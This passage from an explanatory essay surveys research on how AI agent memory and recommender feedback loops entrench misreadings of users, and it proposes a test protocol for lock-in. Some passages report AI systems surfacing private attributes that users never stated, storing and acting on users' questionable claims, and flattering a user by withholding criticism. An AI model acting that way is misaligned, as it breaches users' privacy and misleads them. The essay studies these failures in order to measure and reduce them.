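The most direct study of this loop, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), is about privacy. It simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from US Census records, such as age, occupation and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and each user made 80 requests to an assistant, each in a separate session. The assistant could read its summaries of earlier sessions in only one of the two conditions. The system wrote summaries in both, and the assistant's model later tried to infer the user's attributes from them.

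Averaged over four assistant models, the summaries revealed 59 percent of the attributes when the assistant had used its memory and 53 percent when it hadn't. Since the requests were identical, the difference must have come from the conversations. In 38 percent of its responses, the assistant with memory used a value it could only have known from an earlier session. Often it did so implicitly, for example by planning around a work schedule the user had once mentioned. Users tended to confirm such values or let them pass, and the next summary recorded them again.

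To test whether the loop reinforces itself, Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten sessions while an editing model removed all mentions of certain attributes from the assistant's responses. They first measured how much removing one mention changed the user's next message. If a mention affected only that message, the edits should have prevented about 9 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, but they prevented 21. So a mention also makes later mentions and disclosures more likely.

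Most of the values in this loop were correct. Only 3 percent of responses brought up a wrong value from an earlier session, and the researchers followed what happened to those:

| Fate of a wrong value the assistant brought up | Users spoke freely | Users avoided stating attributes |
|---|---|---|
| User corrected it | 31% | 3% |
| User declined to discuss it | 1% | 9% |
| User did neither | 68% | 88% |
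| Summary recorded it again, uncorrected | 45% | 68% |
| Model inferred it again at the next check | 33% | 52% |

The last two rows overlap with the others. The summaries recorded these values even though the prompt told the model to include only what the user had said and to leave out the assistant's assumptions.

Kaneko and colleagues call such values entrenched, which overstates what they measured. They checked after every fifth session, so a wrong value that "came back" had lasted a few sessions, not necessarily all 80. The summaries were also append-only, so a wrong value stayed in the record whatever the user said later. The editing experiment, the causal part of the study, measured how much users disclosed, not whether errors survived.

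Their claim that users can't leave the loop on their own also depends on what the user wants. A user who only wants the assistant to be accurate can correct a wrong guess, but one who wants to keep their occupation private can't do so without revealing it. Refusing to answer is a poor option in either case. Among simulated users with health insurance, the model's next guess was right 71 percent of the time when they had declined to discuss it, compared with 90 percent when they hadn't. The model apparently took reluctance as a sign that they were uninsured, but the users chose when to refuse, so this is only an association.

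In the small model, treating silence as agreement is a serious fault. Even if informative feedback arrives in one session out of ten and the system reads it fairly, the error grows on average when the system counts more than about 4 percent of the other sessions as support for "brief".

Simulated users may be unusually patient or careless about corrections. To check, the researchers had eight people each hold 30 sessions about matters in their own lives, with the assistant's memory switching on or off every five sessions. For all eight, the model correctly worked out more attributes for the first time with memory on than with it off. With memory on, the participants corrected 5 percent of the attribute values the assistant mentioned and neither confirmed nor challenged 80 percent.

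The pilot makes it more believable that people habitually leave errors uncorrected, but it can't show that they do. The researchers didn't record which of the mentioned values were wrong, so five percent could be most of the errors or very few of them. They had also told participants not to state their attributes, which discourages corrections.

The most effective remedy that kept the benefits of memory was an instruction telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them. In two of the assistant models, the share of responses mentioning an attribute fell from 54 to 12 percent. Helpfulness stayed about the same, and consistency with earlier conversations fell only slightly. However, the instruction explicitly lets the assistant draw on what the user preferred in earlier sessions, so a note such as "prefers brief answers" would still shape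 every reply.

### Errors without a user in the loop

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the benchmark with the audiobook example, tested what an agent does with its own records when there is no user. The agent started with a store of ten records about one figure for an invented company, and in the main test nine of them had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the system drew eight records at random, the model answered a question about the figure, and the system added the answer to the store without removing anything.

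Across five models with 44 runs each, 173 of the 220 runs ended with a store that was mostly or almost entirely false. Another 39 ended mostly true, because the model kept picking out the correct figure until it outnumbered the wrong one. Only eight ended in between. Hardly any runs ended near the average, so a builder who looks only at average accuracy could miss that some users' profiles recover while others get steadily worse.

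Two runs with Gemma 3 27B show that runs can diverge early. In both, seven of the first eight records the model saw were false. In one run, it answered correctly and went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150. In the other, it repeated the false figure and wrote it 146 times. The runs used different invented facts, so luck isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. But in the first 15 runs of the experiment, a run's direction after two steps predicted its outcome in 12 cases, and its direction at step 30 was no better a predictor.

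Even when one model started with one false record out of ten, its store ended up mostly false in half of its 20 runs.

Corrections helped more when they came earlier. The researchers added 15 true records to stores that started mostly false, and varied when in the run they added them. The store ended mostly false in 20 percent of runs when the true records came first, 33 percent when they were spread evenly, 40 percent when they came last, and 47 percent when none were added. These percentages rest on only 15 runs each, but the order held when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule. Early corrections helped more partly because one true record makes up a larger share of a store of ten records than of a store of 150.

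Two safeguards did little or made things worse. The first admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of stored records. This rule was harmless or helpful with an initially mostly true store, but when the store started mostly false, every model's store ended up 99.3 percent false because the rule kept rejecting the correct answer. A user profile that accepts new observations only when they fit the old ones has the same weakness. The second safeguard marked the source of each record, and it helped only when the marks happened to correlate with the truth.

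Chen and colleagues also tested real facts about 36 capital cities. When every record shown to them was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41 percent for those they had learned best. Prior knowledge therefore gives some protection against false records. A model has no prior knowledge of whether a particular user likes long answers, so it is probably less protected against a false record about her than against one about the capital of France.

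These results concern factual records, and the paper makes no claim about how often real products behave this way. The results also depend on random retrieval. With similarity search, which is closer to what products use, the share of runs in which the store ended mostly false fell from 53 to 3 percent when it started mostly true and rose from 93 to 100 percent when it started mostly false. The limit that keeps these stores from becoming wholly false and the effect of early corrections both result from never deleting anything, whereas many memory systems overwrite old entries.

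### Errors that fade

Overwriting can work in the user's favour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false statement in an assistant's third answer and followed it for 12 more turns, with a model playing the user. They ran every conversation in four versions, with the error entering through the memory, the user's next question, both or neither.

When the system rewrote one running memory after each turn, the planted error's effect faded. With one small model, the error raised the chance of an erroneous answer by 58 percentage points on the next turn but by 4 points on the twelfth. With the other, the effect fell from 64 points to 7. The effect fell partly because later questions often had nothing to do with the error. Direct questions about the fact brought out the error more often. When the system kept each exchange as a separate entry, the error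 stayed in the store throughout.

Xiao and colleagues also found that memory sustained the error more than the user's follow-up questions did. Replacing the corrupted memory with a clean one removed 70 percent of the remaining effect. Cleaning only the conversation removed 28 percent, and cleaning both removed 98 percent.

This is good evidence that storing a misreading isn't enough to lock it in. But with one of the two models, errors about preferences lasted longest of the six kinds tested, so the evidence is less reassuring about those. The study also covers 12 turns of a single conversation, and both models had only seven billion parameters.

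### Don't users complain?

The best objection to all of this is that a user who keeps getting thin answers will eventually complain, with something like "I want the full explanation, and please stop shortening things". In the small model, such a complaint is much stronger evidence than an ordinary signal. If complaints like this are right 95 percent of the time, a single one turns odds of 4 to 1 for "brief" into almost 5 to 1 for "detailed", which is enough for a fair reader to correct the error.

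Training experiments support the objection. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned directly from conversations. After 250 interactions, the researchers reversed the user's preference, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon adapted. This method changes the model itself rather than a text summary, but it shows that ordinary interactions can contain enough information to undo an outdated preference.

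The objection works best when the user can see the error and recognize it. If the agent mentions her job at a company she has never worked for, she has good reason to correct it. The same goes for an action with a visible result, such as turning on video for a call with her editor. Even then, many people won't correct a mistake that doesn't affect what they asked for. In Kaneko's simulations, users who could speak freely corrected fewer than a third of the wrong values.

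How openly the agent relies on the value also seems to matter. Users left unanswered or refused to discuss 71 percent of the assistant's unspoken assumptions, compared with 60 percent of its explicit statements and questions. If the agent said "I'll keep this short, as you usually prefer," the hurried user would have an explicit statement to disagree with.

She may well notice the length and ask for more. But a brief answer can be wrong in a way she can't see. The two sentences about database indexes might leave out that every index slows down writing to the table. If she doesn't know this, she won't ask about it, and when her application becomes slow a month later, she will have no reason to connect the slowdown with the agent's memory or to complain.

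Users have even less reason to complain about errors they like. Suppose a user has one bad afternoon, and the agent stores "responds well to encouragement." When it later praises her business plan, she is pleased, and her reply looks like more evidence for the note. The note may even be true in a narrow sense, since most people respond well to encouragement, but it harms her if the agent leaves out criticism because of it.

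The same holds when the stored error is the user's own. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents on 1,600 tasks in which a user makes a claim and the agent can't see that conversation in a later chat. An agent that accepts the claim may write it into the user's profile, for example as a preference for a certain method. In the study, such claims shaped later chats mainly through saved notes. The user won't object to advice based on such a note, because it agrees with her.

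User complaints should therefore correct wrong facts and visible mistakes fairly well, provided the system stores the correction and doesn't file it as an exception. They are much less effective against omissions, flattery and shared false beliefs. Correcting those requires evidence beyond the user's objections, just as a recommender that shows only thrillers needs other evidence to learn much about a viewer's taste for comedies.

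An agent can test its summary by departing from it now and then. The platform in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* always compared its best guess with an answer from another, randomly chosen model, so a wrong guess could lose. Similarly, an agent could occasionally give the hurried user a full explanation and see whether she uses it. If the stored line is right, she gets a few answers that are longer than she wanted. The agent also has to record which answers were experiments, or it may mistake them for her usual style at the next update.

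## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

A streaming service that offers a viewer only thrillers gets no data on how she reacts to comedies, and an agent that gives a user only short answers has the same problem with long ones. Researchers began studying this problem in recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for each user, long before they began studying agent memory. They have simulated it many times and run experiments on hundreds of thousands of real users.

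A service that recommends only thrillers to a viewer can go wrong in two ways. Its estimate of her taste can be wrong, because she would enjoy the comedies it never recommends. Or her taste can change through exposure, so that after a year of thrillers she really does prefer them.

A test for lock-in would catch a summary that was wrong about the user, but not one that became true because the agent changed her preferences. If months of two-sentence answers teach the hurried user to like them, "prefers brief answers" becomes accurate. A tester who compares a model that reads her full log with one that reads the summary will then find no difference between their estimates.

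### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what the system's decisions change. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the hurried user.

| Loop | What the decision changes | What it could mean for the hurried user |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who keeps using the system | She gets thin answers and leaves |
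| Individual | What the person is really like | She comes to prefer short answers |
| Feature | What the system has measured about the person | Her history fills up with short answers that the agent chose |
| ML model | Which examples the system can learn from | The agent sees no reactions to long answers |
| Outcome | The response itself | A short answer prompts a short reply, which looks like a taste for brevity |

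The viewer who is never shown a comedy is an example of an ML model loop, and the viewer whose taste changes is an example of an individual loop. Several loops can run at once.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop with a recommender that decided whether to show one video to each of 1,000 users. In the individual loop, users who saw the video grew more interested and the others lost interest, until the two groups differed widely in interest. In the outcome loop, showing the video made a click more likely whatever the user thought of it. The system's estimates of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

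The ML model loop mostly caused delay. The system quickly learned to predict the keener group, but it learned little about the other group because it rarely showed them the video. Its predictions for that group became accurate only because noise in the data occasionally pushed a prediction above the threshold for showing the video.

Feedback can also remove an error. In the feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and the error disappeared as accurate click data came in. An agent's misreading could fade the same way, as long as the new evidence is accurate and the agent keeps collecting it.

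### Learning only from what the system showed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied what happens when a system learns from clicks without accounting for its own influence on them, which they call *algorithmic confounding*. Their simulated users had fixed tastes, so any change in behaviour had to come from the recommendations.

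Each simulation had 100 users, and ten new items arrived in every round. Each round, a user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was in the list. Four ordinary algorithms produced the lists, each using popularity, item descriptions, social connections or patterns across users. The researchers compared these lists with random ones and with ideal ones, which ranked items by how much the user would actually like them.

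Each algorithm was tested under two conditions. In one, it was trained once, after 50 rounds, and stayed the same for the next 50. In the other, it was trained after ten rounds and then retrained after every round on all the data so far.

To measure the effect, the researchers paired each user with the one the algorithm considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who had each picked ten items, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33. When the algorithms were trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal lists, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, it kept growing under all four algorithms, and users didn't get correspondingly better items. The users who did worst were generally those whose choices had become most like their partner's.

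In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with new software and 400 trials per algorithm in each condition, and got broadly the same result. The agreement is not fully independent, because the original description was ambiguous and the team tried many readings of it before settling on the one that best matched the original results.

The relevant comparison for memory is between training once and training repeatedly, since the users' tastes were the same in both conditions. An agent that updates its summary after every conversation, without recording which answers it chose to give, is closer to the repeated condition. Neither paper measures how wrong a system was about any one person.

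### When exposure changes the user's taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled the individual loop. A number represents the user's interest in each item, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. When the system shows her an item, the chance that she clicks on it is

*P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−interest)).*

Interest of zero gives a 50 percent chance, and interest of 1 gives about 73 percent. Her reaction then changes her interest by a small step, δ:

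*new interest = old interest + δ if she clicks, or old interest − δ if she doesn't.*

Suppose δ is 0.01 and her interest is 1. Each showing then raises her interest by an average of 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, which speeds up the rise. If her interest is below zero, the same rule pushes it down. This happens as long as the system keeps showing the item, even if it misjudges nothing.

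Jiang and colleagues call the process *degenerate* if interest moves without limit from where it started. In *weak* degeneracy, interest eventually passes any given bound but may come back in between. In *strong* degeneracy, it goes to an extreme and stays there. They proved that weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, at high and low levels, the average step moves interest outwards by at least a fixed amount.

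In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For about half the items, δ was negative and a click lowered interest, as with a song the user gets tired of. They write that interest in every item moves to an extreme, but their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't cover the items with negative δ. For those items, high interest leads to clicks, which bring the interest back down.

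Each of five algorithms had 100 items and showed the user five of them at every step, for 5,000 steps. The table ranks the algorithms by how fast they moved the user's interests away from their starting point, averaged over 30 runs.

| Speed | Algorithm | How it chose the five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ |
| 2 | Oracle | Those the user liked most at that moment, with no error |
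| 3 | Thompson sampling | Drew a plausible estimate for each item at random and took the highest |
| 4 | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it had never shown, then those with the highest estimate plus a bonus for few showings |
| Slowest | Random | At random |

With every algorithm except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

The Oracle always has a perfect profile of the user, yet it narrowed her interests faster than the two algorithms that had to learn about her from clicks. Correcting every misreading in a memory summary would therefore do nothing to stop this loop. If the model correctly describes how tastes change, always acting on an accurate profile makes the loop worse.

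Greater accuracy doesn't always speed up the change, though. Adding a little random error to the Oracle's estimates sped it up, because the error led the Oracle to items that the user could come to like even more. Only larger errors slowed it down. As remedies, the researchers preferred to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items in proportion to the number shown.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, asked whether ordinary human unpredictability would break the loop. Random ups and downs in interest didn't stop it, but occasional resets, in which the user loses interest and starts afresh, did limit it. By their formula, with an average step of 0.005 and a complete reset about once in 100 steps, the expected interest stays below about 0.5. These resets are changes in the user's own taste, for example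 when she changes jobs, so clearing a profile wouldn't have the same effect.

Both papers assume that a user's reaction to an item changes how much she likes it. In Khritankov and Pilkevich's model, a click never lowers her interest, but in Jiang and colleagues' model, it lowers her interest in about half the items. The simulations show what follows from these rules, but they can't show whether real people's tastes change this way, or whether exposure affects a preference for short answers at all.

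### What happens on real platforms

The evidence from real users is mixed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, one group received ten podcasts chosen from their music history, and the other received the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

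Personal recommendations raised the number of podcasts played by 29 percent. Among people who played at least one, the variety of categories each person listened to, measured by entropy, was 11.5 percent lower. The abstract presents this difference as an effect of personalisation, but the researchers acknowledge in the text that the figure isn't causal. Personalisation also changed who listened at all, so the two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable.

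The Spotify experiment also had no feedback loop. The recommendations stayed the same for the two weeks, and they disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast. The experiment shows the effect of one round of personalized recommendations, which is closer to a summary shaping an answer than to an agent repeatedly rewriting its summary.

Other studies have found differing effects. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a comparison on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Jingdong, in which personalised recommendations reinforced people's existing preferences and led to worse decisions than non-personalised ones. It also covers a randomised experiment in online retail by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated sales on fewer products overall. Holtz and colleagues explain how both can happen.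 If four customers who each buy a different product all switch to buying the same two, each customer buys a wider variety, but the shop sells two products instead of four.

People can also narrow their own choices without a recommender system. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) starts from earlier research on film viewers, whose choices narrowed over time, but less so when they received recommendations. The paper's explanation is that people avoid films they know little about. A recommendation makes an unfamiliar film less risky by giving them information about it. An agent could do the same for the hurried user by showing her that a longer answer contains something she needs.

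Some people consume a narrower range of items because they know what they like, so narrowing doesn't prove that a recommender's profile of a user is wrong. These field studies therefore don't show how often recommenders misjudge their users, which is the most important question for lock-in.

### When a language model writes the profile

The recommenders above represent a user as numbers. Newer ones let a language model write a description of the user, much as an agent does. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when the output of such systems becomes their later training data. It covered three systems. In one, a language model wrote profiles, in another it invented extra purchases to help with new items, and in the third it made the recommendations itself. The data came from MovieLens (film ratings), Amazon book reviews and Yelp.

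The researchers trained each system on the earlier part of the data and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each user as that user had actually consumed during it. The simulation recorded the recommendations as if the user had consumed them, and the system then trained on the enlarged history. A mixing share set how much of each period's new data came from recommendations rather than the user's actual choices, with all of it coming from recommendations at 1.0 and half at 0.5.

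The profiles contained many errors before the loop began. On MovieLens, the model guessed users' occupation wrong 93 percent of the time, their age 74 percent and their gender 25 percent. It described many users as film critics, though nobody in the data has that occupation. These rates are high partly because a list of films contains little information about someone's job, and a more careful system would have left the occupation field empty. These errors are the kind of over-inference that MirageBench measured, here in a working recommender.

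Over the five periods, recommendations leaned more and more towards popular items. The loop hardly made the user profiles worse, but it didn't correct them either. The error rate for occupation stayed above 93 percent, and the share of MovieLens users whom the model took for men rose only from 85.9 to 86.8 percent. With a mixing share of 1.0, recommendations also became less accurate, by up to 6 percent on MovieLens for the system in which the model chose the items.

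Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history that model gave the most attention. For 86 to 92 percent of users, it was one the system had recommended earlier. When the mixing share was 0.5, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 percent, and accuracy improved over the five periods instead of declining. The researchers infer that real choices keep the system anchored to the user. This is likely, but the fall in attention is weak evidence for it. Half as many recommended items entered the histories, so we would expect a drop of about this size even if the model just attended to recent items, regardless of who chose them.

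The main assumption is that users accept what they are recommended. At a mixing share of 1.0, users never refuse a recommendation, which the researchers call a stress test rather than a realistic setting. A memory system makes the same assumption if it records every answer the user didn't object to as one she liked. The 0.5 condition suggests that a moderate amount of real evidence helps a lot, which is encouraging for a builder.

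In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested whether 64 employees of the music service Deezer recognised themselves in profiles written by three language models. The models wrote each profile from 15 of the person's most-played tracks over a period of between 30 days and a year. Each participant rated 12 profiles of themselves and five of other people, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7.

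Participants rated their own profiles clearly higher than other people's, so the descriptions weren't so vague that they would fit anyone. The length of the listening period made no significant difference, but the choice of model did. People with narrow tastes recognised themselves more readily than people with broad ones. Profiles with a lot of rap got lower ratings and profiles with a lot of metal got higher ones, even after the researchers adjusted for what people usually listened to.

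A person may rate a profile highly overall even if one line in it is false. One participant's history included eight plays of "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". One model inferred an interest in calming, atmospheric sound, and another wrote that the person seemed to use music for relaxation. The participant may have been playing it for a dog. They gave the second profile a 7, so either the inference was right or they didn't mind that it was wrong.

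Another participant noticed that their profile left out genres they loved but seldom played, such as Afrobeat, and said, "I don't know how to find good tracks for these genres." This is the ML model loop as a user experiences it. The service doesn't offer the music, so the user doesn't play it, and the profile leaves it out.

Profiles that people rated higher led to only slightly better recommendations with two of the models, and the link wasn't reliable with the third. Builders can learn something by asking users whether a summary sounds right, but they still have to test whether it leads to good answers.

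### Correcting for unequal exposure

If the system records what it showed, it can partly correct for having shown some things more than others. Suppose the hurried user's log covers 100 sessions:

| Style of answer | Times shown | Times approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Detailed | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The agent gave the user 90 brief answers and 10 detailed ones. She approved 45 of the brief answers (50%) and 8 of the detailed ones (80%), so she approved detailed answers at a higher rate. If a model counts only approvals, "prefers brief answers" will seem well supported, because she was shown nine times as many brief answers.

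We can also do the same calculation by dividing each style's approvals by the share of sessions in which it appeared. That gives 45/0.9 = 50 and 8/0.1 = 80, the approvals we would expect if the agent had used only that style for all 100 sessions. In a preliminary test with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting methods could make users' choices less alike and get them better items. They advise platforms to at least log what the system recommended alongside what users did.

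The agent can make this correction only from the raw log, because the stored line "prefers brief answers" doesn't include the 90 or the 10.

Ten trials are weak evidence, however. Even if she approved of detailed answers only half the time, there would be a little over a 5 percent chance of her approving at least eight out of ten. A 95 percent confidence interval for her true approval rate runs from about 49 to 94 percent for detailed answers, compared with 40 to 60 percent for brief ones. Mistakes also matter more in a small sample. If one of the eight approvals was only a polite "thanks", the rate for detailed answers drops from 80 to 70 percent, whereas the same mistake about a brief answer would lower the rate for brief answers by only one point.

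More trials won't help if the comparison is unfair. For example, the agent may have given detailed answers only when she asked for them, or only to difficult questions. Her 80 percent then applies only to those occasions, and she might still want short answers to everything else. Dividing by exposure works only if the agent chose the style at random or compares answers to similar questions. If the agent has never given a detailed answer, it can't calculate a rate for that style.

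So the agent has to vary its answers on purpose. The UCB algorithm in Jiang and colleagues' simulation does this by adding a larger bonus to options the system has tried less. After these 100 sessions, the bonus would be about 0.41 for brief answers and 1.24 for detailed ones. The totals would be 0.91 and 2.04, so the next answer would be detailed. As detailed answers accumulate, their bonus shrinks and her reactions count for more.

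How many approvals the agent loses by trying detailed answers depends on whether the stored line is right. Suppose it is, and the user approves of 80 percent of brief answers and 50 percent of detailed ones. Each detailed answer then earns 0.3 fewer approvals on average, so the agent loses about nine over 30 of them. In return, it gets a much better estimate of how often she approves of detailed answers. If she approved 24 out of 30, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 91 percent. But at one detailed answer every ten sessions, collecting 30 takes 300 sessions, which could be most of a year.

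Approval rates also weight every session equally, although an unwanted page of explanation is a bigger problem an hour before a deadline than on a quiet afternoon. A sensible agent would experiment when little is at stake, but what it learns then may not apply when the user is under pressure.

There is little evidence that such corrections keep working over time. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that had tested a correction in a live system or over repeated rounds of training. They also cite simulations in which corrections that worked at first failed later.

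### Where the comparison with a personal agent breaks down

A recommender usually has to work with clicks, but the hurried user can write "explain this properly", so the agent can learn about a kind of answer it hasn't been giving. She can also ask for a long answer at any time, so the agent doesn't fully control what she sees. The agent could also ask whether she wants detail by giving two sentences and offering to continue, which wouldn't make her read a page. Recommender simulations therefore probably overstate how long an agent would stay ignorant of a preference that its user is aware of and willing to mention.

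A text profile is also readable. Users can easily understand and dispute "prefers brief answers", but not the list of numbers that represents them in a conventional recommender. The Deezer participants noticed missing genres and misattributed songs straight away, but were less sure about other claims. One couldn't judge the descriptions that mentioned artists' home countries, because they didn't know where all the artists came from.

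The agent's problem is harder because it has less data. A large recommender can learn from millions of people, so even if it has never shown a comedy to one viewer, it can estimate her reaction from viewers like her. An agent that learns only from its own user may have 100 sessions, spread over different tasks and moods, and only ten of them may contain the kind of answer in question.

The agent could fill the gap with what most users like, and language models already do some of this by drawing on their general knowledge of people. But the systems in Chaney's simulations also borrowed from similar users, which made people's choices more alike than their tastes were. If most people in a hurry do like short answers, relying on the average will help the agent read most of them correctly but make it more likely to misread her.

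## Testing an agent for lock-in

A builder can't easily tell from live traffic whether an agent has locked in a misreading, because nobody has a reliable record of what each user prefers. With invented users, the builder can decide on the preferences first and then write the conversations. Spencer (2026) argues for this order in *Ground Truth First* because benchmark makers usually do the reverse, extracting the answer key from dialogues a model has already generated. Spencer cites an audit that found errors in 6.4 percent of the answer key for LoCoMo, one of the benchmarks in the Mem0 test.

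### Writing the scripts

Each scenario needs three users. For the running example, they could be:

| User | Session 1 | Sessions 2 to 20 | Right answers by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread user | Asks for one-line answers and mentions a Friday deadline once | Welcomes explanations and asks for more of them | Detailed |
| Twin | Asks the same questions but says nothing about length | Same as the misread user | Detailed |
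| Truly brief user | Same as the misread user | Keeps asking for short answers, deadline or not | Brief |

The misread user and her twin differ only in the first session, so if the agent consistently treats them differently at session 20, the first session caused the difference. The misread user and the truly brief user start identically, so the agent can tell them apart only by what happens later.

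Some scripts should state the contrary evidence outright ("I like to know why things work"), and others should only imply it through follow-up questions, because an agent could pass a test made of plain statements and still fail most real users. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) found that a model using Mem0 could later recall 98 percent of the preferences that users had stated directly, but only 31 percent of those that came up in passing, for example in an email the user wanted polished.

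### Running the test

1. Give each user an empty memory, play session 1, and let the system update its memory as usual.
2. Check whether the misreading is now in the stored text. If it isn't, extraction avoided the error, and the tester can plant "prefers brief answers" by hand in a second run to test the later steps.
3. Play the remaining sessions in order, with normal updates.
4. After sessions 2, 5, 10 and 20, copy the memory, ask the copy a test question such as "How does a database index work?", and then delete the copy. Otherwise the test question and its answer would become part of the log.
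5. Have a judge who doesn't know which user or condition an answer came from score it against a checklist written in advance. One item might be whether the answer mentions that indexes slow down writing. Counting words would reward padding.

Twenty sessions may be too few. Spencer compared five memory designs after three weeks and after nine weeks of invented history. A design that kept a fixed-size set of notes led at three weeks, but by nine weeks its recall of early material had fallen from 96 to 72 percent, and a design that stored facts with their sources had overtaken it. The test covered only six invented users, though the reversal appeared for all six when a second model judged the answers. The last checkpoint should therefore fall near the end of the period the builder wants to make claims about.

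### Four controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full log instead of the summary | The evidence was too weak, or the model couldn't use it |
| Memory switched off | The model would have answered anyone this way |
| Sessions in a different order | The result depends on where the ambiguous session fell |
| A user for whom the early reading is true | The agent passes by forgetting everything |

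A test of an agent's memory should compare it with the full log as well as with no memory. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, Gupta (2026) had models predict how 200 people would rate coats on a five-point scale, based on 24 earlier ratings from each person. The average error of Qwen3-4B, a small model, was 1.69 points with no history, 1.16 with memories that Mem0 had extracted, and 1.07 with the full history. A tester who only switched memory on and off would have seen a large improvement but missed that the extracted memories gave worse predictions than the full history. The comparison also needs a model that can use the full log well. In the same test, predicting each person's own average for every coat gave an error of 0.99, which was lower than Qwen's error with the full history.

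The baseline should read the log of the summary agent's own conversations. But that log will contain little contrary evidence if short answers have discouraged the user from asking for more. To check for this, the tester can run a second agent that uses the full log from session 1 onward. If that agent's user kept asking for explanations and the summary agent's user stopped, the summary has changed what the user asks, and therefore the evidence in the log.

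In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, agents relied on a user's questionable claim in 68.1 percent of later chats when they had saved it and 35.6 percent when they had saved nothing, so about half of the first figure would probably have occurred without a note. The difference is a little unreliable because the agents chose which claims to save. It shrank from 32.5 to 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task. A tester can avoid this problem by controlling whether memory is on or off.

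To test whether order matters, the tester moves the ambiguous session from the start to the middle and changes nothing else. If this changes the summary agent's final answers but not those of the full-log baseline, the early entry has probably affected how the agent interpreted later sessions. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes this effect in simulated doctors who shared a patient's record. Early notes shaped their later reasoning even when new findings contradicted those notes, and hiding the notes weakened the effect. The tester has to run both agents on both orders, because a recent request can reasonably count for more than an old one.

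The test also needs a user whom the agent read correctly at the start, such as one who really does want brief answers. An agent that wiped its memory every night would never lock in a misreading, but it would fail this user, who would have to repeat her request every day. The tester can therefore give credit for a scenario only when the agent treats both this user and the misread one correctly, much as Chen and colleagues scored accepted and ignored proposals in pairs.

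### Four measures

- *Survival after n sessions* is the share of misread users whose answers still follow the misreading at session *n*, out of those for whom it entered the memory. The tester calculates the same share for the stored text.
- *Sessions to recovery* is the number of sessions until the answers are right at two checkpoints in a row. The median works better than the mean, since some scripts may never recover.
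- *Return after correction* is the share of recovered scripts that go wrong again later, as the agent's location did in the progress note that Choi and colleagues followed. For the stored text, the tester should count a missing line separately from a corrected one.
- *Loss of true preferences* is the share of truly brief users who no longer get brief answers.

Suppose the misreading entered the memory in all 40 scenarios, and 24 misread users still get thin answers at session ten. Survival is 24/40, or 60 percent. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of

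*0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.15,*

or about 45 to 75 percent. Now suppose the full-log baseline also gives thin answers in 6 of those 24 scenarios. The model failed to use the evidence there even when it had all of it, so only 18 scenarios, or 45 percent, are candidates for lock-in. That interval runs from about 30 to 60 percent.

Forty scenarios can reveal a serious problem, but they measure improvements imprecisely. If a new consolidation prompt lowered the count from 24 to 18 and the two runs were treated as separate samples, the confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −7 to +37 percentage points. Comparing the versions scenario by scenario would usually narrow that interval. Halving the margin of error on each percentage would take 160 different scenarios rather than four runs of the same 40, because repeated runs of one script tend to have similar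 results.

A low survival rate also means little by itself, because the agent may be forgetting correct preferences too. For example, it might still give thin answers to only 4 of the misread users but have forgotten the preference of 30 of the 40 users who really do want brief answers.

### Checking both the text and the behaviour

Agents often don't act on information in their context, so searching the memory for "prefers brief answers" can't replace the test questions, though it would take less work. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In an early episode, a simulated user settles a value, such as a refund amount, that the agent needs to complete a task in a later episode. On the hard tier, the user changes the value in between, and only the latest one counts.

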